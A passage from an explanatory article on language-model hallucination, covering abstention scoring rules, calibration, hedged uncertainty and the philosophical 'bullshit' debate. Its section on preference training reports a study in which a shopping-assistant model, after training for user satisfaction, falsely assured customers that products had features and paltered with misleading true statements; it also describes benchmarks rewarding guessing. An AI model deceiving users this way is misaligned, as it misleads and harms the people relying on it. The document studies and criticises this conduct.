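Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) - (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p - t$. Answering therefore scores higher on average than abstaining only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, the penalty for an error is 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty as 2, which does not match its formula.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right then gains 0.2 points on average, and one that is 70% likely loses 0.2.

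Ordinary accuracy corresponds to $t = 0$. Errors cost nothing, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining.

The rule can also favour a vaguer answer. In the example of the painter's year of birth, "1961" has a probability of 0.40, so a calibrated model that gives this answer at $t = 0.75$ loses 1.4 points on average. "Between 1960 and 1962" has a probability of 0.85 and gains 0.4 points on average, if the grader accepts a range. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the term "behavioral calibration" for giving the most useful answer that meets the stated threshold. Testers can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

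The penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But if a correct answer adds one point, an error subtracts one and an abstention scores zero, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with about −5 points per 100 questions to o4-mini's −56, though both score below a system that never answers.

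The same paper tested a simple way to abstain. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its answers were consistent, and the system abstained if they were not. The error rates below are accuracy minus the score with a one-point penalty.

| Model | Correct, one answer | Correct, with the check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
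| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors in three models and a third in Claude, but it also removed correct answers from every model. Stating the penalty in the instructions was not enough to make the models abstain when they should. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

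A system can also use an answer's share of the votes as its confidence, but only if the shares are calibrated. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's vote shares were much higher than its accuracy, so a system that answered whenever the raw share reached 0.75 would give many answers that had less than a 75% chance of being correct.

### Calibration and discrimination

Even a calibrated model can be bad at deciding when to abstain, because that takes discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but any confidence threshold would either accept all its answers or reject them all.

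Suppose that another model is also right 60% of the time but assigns 0.9 to half of its answers and 0.3 to the other half, and both figures are accurate. A threshold of 0.75 blocks the answers assigned 0.3. The remaining answers are 90% correct, but the threshold also blocks a quarter of all the correct answers. Adjusting the first model's confidence levels could not achieve this, because answers with the same confidence would all be adjusted to the same new level.

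Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, values for realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

Declining to answer can reduce errors, but it also withholds correct answers. One simulation used 25,000 answers from a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions and had an AUROC of 0.71. To be wrong on only 5% of questions, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers, which reduced them from 75% of all questions to 36%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of its correct answers, and that share falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95.

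These figures come from invented score distributions, and the consistency check did better on real models. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, it removed about 68% of the errors and 14% of the correct answers. In the simulation, removing the same proportion of errors would also remove roughly 38% of the correct answers. But the check left Gemini with 9% errors and GPT-5 with 14%, and the remaining errors are harder to catch because the model repeated them. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never be able to separate all their errors from their correct answers, though they accept that better ways of reading a model's internal activations might help separate more of them.

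### Long texts and stated uncertainty

Thresholds are harder to apply to texts with many claims. Suppose a biography makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is about 35%. If one falsehood makes the whole text an error, as in the simplest version of the scoring rule, a system with a 75% threshold should withhold the biography, even though each claim passes individually.

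The system could instead vote on each claim and keep those with enough support. This requires it to split the texts into claims and match them across samples. The resulting text could also contain inconsistent claims, such as a year of birth from one version and an age from another. Support for obscure details is also hard to interpret. If only two of 20 biographies name a particular person as the painter's teacher, the other 18 may disagree or may not mention a teacher.

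Yona and colleagues propose a third option besides asserting a claim and withholding it, which is to state the claim together with its uncertainty. They call the expression faithful if its strength matches the model's own confidence. For a response that makes a set of claims $A$, the score is

$$1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\left|\text{dec}(a) - \text{conf}(a)\right|$$

Here $\text{conf}(a)$ is the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the claim, and $\text{dec}(a)$ is the probability a reader would give the claim from the response's wording alone. If the model's confidence in 1961 is 0.40, the flat statement "The painter was born in 1961" has a $\text{dec}$ of about 1 and scores 0.4. If readers take "It may have been 1961" to mean a probability of 0.45, that sentence scores 0.95. On a version of the score that weights all levels of confidence equally, a model whose wording is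 unrelated to its confidence gets 0.5, and current models typically get 0.5 to 0.7.

The method suits long texts because it can flag one doubtful date in a biography and leave the rest stated plainly. It also keeps correct answers that abstention would discard. But $\text{conf}(a)$ counts only contradictions, so an invented detail that appears in no other sample gets full confidence.

Yona and colleagues also redefine a hallucination as a confident error, so a hedged falsehood no longer counts as one. Hedged falsehoods are still false, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* argues that withholding them may be better for users who ignore warnings. If a model repeats the same false answer in every sample, a faithful response states it without hedging, and Yona and colleagues expect only better knowledge to correct such errors.

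## Whether these findings show that language models are indifferent to truth

Some philosophers object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model was trying to describe the world and misperceived it. They prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined in a 1986 essay as speech made without concern for whether it is true. This criticism concerns how a statement is produced, so it matters whether the learned probabilities favour true claims and how decoding uses those probabilities.

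### The charge

In Frankfurt's account, a liar pays attention to the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter ignores it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. The statement may be true. Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that the bullshitter always tries to deceive people about "his enterprise". The politician, for example, seems to be reporting a fact but only wants to please the audience.

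The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the idea to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They call an utterance bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and soft bullshit if not.

Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. Any intentions it does have come from its design, and it was designed to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it. They accept that its output will be right more often than chance, because true sentences are often likely ones. But they point out that human bullshitters are also right more often than chance, because some truth makes them more convincing. Their more tentative case for hard bullshit treats ChatGPT's function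 of imitating a human speaker as something like an intention to pass for one, which depends on disputed theories of mind.

On this view, even a correct answer is bullshit, since the same process produced it. High accuracy alone therefore cannot refute the charge.

### What the location of an error implies

A model with no sensitivity to the truth would guess blindly among the painter's nine possible birth years and be right 11% of the time. With a fully calibrated model, greedy decoding is right 40% of the time and a random draw from the model's probabilities is right 27.3% of the time. The random draw therefore keeps only 56% of greedy decoding's advantage over blind guessing. This makes a decoding error poor evidence that the model is indifferent to truth. The model's probabilities favoured the true claim, but the sampler, which has no other information about truth, used them only partly.

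Base models are sensitive to truth on many factual questions, where the probability they give their leading claim roughly matches how often it is right. But they learn this from text that people wrote, and they pick up those people's myths in the same way.

Frankfurt's description fits best when the model has no information, as with a birthday that appears nowhere in the training data. Equal probabilities for every date represent this accurately, but decoding selects one date, which appears in the output without any sign of doubt.

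A different problem arises when a network stores a fact but does not state it, because the fact does not determine its answer. This also happens to people who care about the truth, for instance when they cannot recall a name they know.

### Whether tracking the truth is enough

In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) compares a language model to a compass. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" completes a true sentence. The obvious reply is that a compass is indifferent to north. It points to magnetic north even where that differs from true north, just as a model follows common opinion even where it is wrong.

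This reply is more convincing for base models than for post-trained ones. According to Wyatt's *Output first*, a set of lecture slides, Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) object that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent. Routledge's journal article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), draws on theories of what artefacts are for, including Larry Wright's, which holds roughly that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. If developers keep the version of a model that answers more questions correctly, then by this standard correct answers are part of its function and no longer a by-product. Pleasing users is also part of its function if developers keep the version that users like best.

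*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that preference training creates "structural indifference" because human ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth. This is too sweeping as a claim about post-training in general, since developers also reward correct solutions and raters can mark down false answers they notice. But rewarding only correctness encourages just one kind of concern for truth, because it does not reward a model for saying that an answer is a guess.

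Whether any of this counts as caring about truth depends on what caring requires. A summary of a 2025 article on DeepSeek, *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"*, calls the charge of bullshitting a category error, because Frankfurt's concept presupposes a kind of agency that language models lack. If caring about truth takes a mind, a mindless system can neither care about truth nor be indifferent to it in the way the politician is. Hicks and colleagues avoid this objection by treating indifference as simply a lack of concern. They admit that a rock also lacks concern for truth and is not a bullshitter, but they reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like speech.

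That answer makes the charge depend on what the system does. If behaviour is enough to make a machine indifferent to truth, then behaviour that is sensitive to truth should count against the charge, even without evidence about the system's mental states. A critic can still ask for more than a correlation with the truth, such as a process that detects false claims and removes them.

Routledge also argues that bullshit requires an ulterior motive. Actors rehearsing a play are indifferent to the truth of their lines, but nobody accuses them of bullshitting. This is a good objection to the definition of soft bullshit, which seems to include the actors. It is a weaker defense of chatbots, because the audience knows that a play is fiction, while someone who asks a chatbot for a date of birth expects a fact.

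### Judging the process or the output

Fisher excludes actors by limiting her definition to responses to requests for facts. She thinks a language model may be no more a speaker than the wind is when it makes a "shhh" sound in the trees, so she defines "mindless bullshitting" without referring to mental states. A system does it when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Plain next-word generation counts, but checking the output or retrieving the answer from a source does not, even if the source is poor and the answer is false.

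In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT described one in the summer of 1992, with photographers present. A month later, given the same prompt, it said there was no record of the event. Fisher thought at first that ChatGPT might have begun checking its answers, but she notes that other users still got false accounts. One answer from each month is not enough to show that ChatGPT had changed, since random sampling from the same model could produce both.

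Fisher's test does not clearly classify some decoding methods. Semantic entropy, which she mentions as an emerging way to detect false output, compares a model's answers with one another, although she describes it as a search for the content in reference texts. If agreement among samples is a form of assessment, a vote over 20 answers would clear a system of the charge of indifference to truth, even with the underlying model unchanged. But a vote can also make a false answer more certain. It may be better to say that the model's probabilities already contain a rough assessment of each claim, and that single-draw decoding uses this assessment badly.

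Wyatt proposes to judge the output instead. An assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. By this standard, a list of five nonexistent articles is bullshit but a referee report that finds real flaws in a draft is not, whereas Hicks and colleagues would have to call both bullshit.

A system is bullshitting, in Wyatt's terms, when it runs a process that produces bullshit more often than not. Whether a model is bullshitting can therefore depend on the decoding method. Suppose a fully calibrated model gives one year a probability of 0.60 and eight others 0.05 each, and a wrong year is of no use to the person asking. The system is wrong 40% of the time with greedy decoding, which is not bullshitting, but 62% of the time if it samples from these probabilities, which is. Wyatt's account is practical for users, but it no longer addresses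 indifference, since a date of birth guessed at random is not bullshit if it turns out to be right and useful.

### What preference training did to one model's claims

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference directly. For each statement, they compare the model's internal belief $p$, the probability it gives to the statement being true, with its explicit claim $y$, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The Bullshit Index is

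$$BI = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. The index is near 0 if claims follow beliefs and near 1 if they are unrelated. A consistent liar, who always claims the opposite, also scores near 0, since lying requires attention to the truth. So does a model that sincerely repeats a false belief.

The researchers tested two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters as shopping assistants. A customer asked whether any of three products had a certain feature, and they controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest one. The table shows the larger model's claims before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

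| The assistant's information | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after | Expressed uncertainty, before | Expressed uncertainty, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

The index rose by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them.

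Random sampling can also raise the index, in principle. Suppose a model gives half of a set of statements a probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.4. If it asserts only those at 0.6, its claims correlate perfectly with its beliefs and the index is 0. If it asserts each statement with a probability equal to its belief, as sampling at temperature 1 might, the correlation falls to about 0.2 and the index rises to 0.8, even though its beliefs are the same.

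Sampling cannot explain the main result, though. In a decoding error, the true claim is more probable than the false one, so the false claim's probability is below one half. After training, the model claimed the feature in 67.9% of the cases where, according to its information, the product lacked it. If the responses were plain samples, the false claim must have been at least as probable as the true one in at least 36% of those cases. Where the feature was not specified, the same calculation gives at least 69%.

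In this case, the index therefore mainly detected a policy the model learned in training. Liang and colleagues measured the model's belief by asking it a separate multiple-choice question, and took its claim from its conversation with the customer. The gap is between the model's distributions under two prompts, so a different sampler would not close it. Greedy decoding from the trained model would probably give many of the same false assurances.

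This is the best evidence in the debate for something like Frankfurt's indifference, but it covers only small models and one kind of reward. Even after training, the model's claims depended somewhat on the facts, since it said the product had the feature 30 percentage points more often when the product did than when it did not.

Liang and colleagues also used a language model to look for paltering, or misleading people with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. After training, paltering became the most harmful of the four behaviors they studied, and the loss to shoppers associated with it nearly doubled. Tests of factual accuracy would miss paltering because the statements are true. However, the labels are uncertain because human judges hardly agreed on which responses counted as paltering.

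### Who makes the claim

A model might give 1961 a probability of 0.40 and 1962 a probability of 0.25 as a painter's birth year. Only the decoded text, "The painter was born in 1962", is a claim, and it omits these probabilities. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the view that such a sentence could pass on knowledge much as a human assertion does, if an earlier information state reliably caused it. Random sampling weakens the causal link between the state and the sentence, because the same state can produce 1961 in one reply and 1962 in the next.

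Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the game of twenty questions to show why looking for a single speaker behind the text is a mistake. A human player thinks of an object and answers yes or no until the other player guesses it. A chatbot told to think of an object does not fix on one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares this with a version described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the players choose no object at the start and their answers gradually create one.

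Greedy decoding would hide the effect, because the chatbot would normally name the same object every time. That would not prove that it had chosen the object at the start. A better test would be to stop the game after each question, ask for the object and see whether it changed. Shanahan and colleagues note that a system could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. Current reasoning models can do this if the record stays in the context for later turns.

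Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a model does not literally believe or intend anything but plays characters who do. They compare three ways in which such a character can say something false:

- It makes something up, and regenerating the reply gives answers with very different meanings.
- It errs "in good faith" because the network has stored wrong or outdated information, and the answers hardly vary. A model trained before the 2022 World Cup final would keep naming France as champions.
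- It plays a deceiver, whose answers may also be stable but change with what the listener knows. A dishonest car dealer would lie about the car's age to one buyer and about its mileage to another.

In the first case, no answer is clearly the most probable, and in the second, a false claim is. A decoding error fits neither case. If 19 out of 20 regenerated replies give the right year, the wrong one is more like a slip of the tongue. The test also depends on the kind of model. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models and were unsure how far their account would apply after fine-tuning. A model trained with reinforcement learning may repeat an arbitrary guess every time, which would look like an error in good faith.

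Language models seem to have learned that people should assert only what they believe. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested what models predict a speaker will say, using sentences of the form "It is raining, but I don't believe it", which can be true but sound absurd. Most of the models predicted that a speaker would not say such sentences, even when they were literally true. However, the study only covered predictions about other speakers, and a decoder does not apply the rule about belief to the model's own output.

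If the claim has no single speaker, responsibility for it has to lie with people, since people chose the formula that the decoder applies to the model's probabilities. Hicks and colleagues point to users, such as a student who hands in a generated essay without caring whether it is true, and to designers who make a program sound like a person. The company that deploys the model has more control than either over how probabilities become statements. From the same probabilities for the painter, it could have the system answer "1961", "probably between 1960 and 1962" or "I don't know". Users of the leading commercial models can rarely change the sampling settings, so that choice now belongs largely to the developers.

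*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* proposes making providers legally responsible for truthfulness. Such a duty would have to cover more than the sampling settings, because no choice of settings would make a model rank the truth above a myth it has learned.
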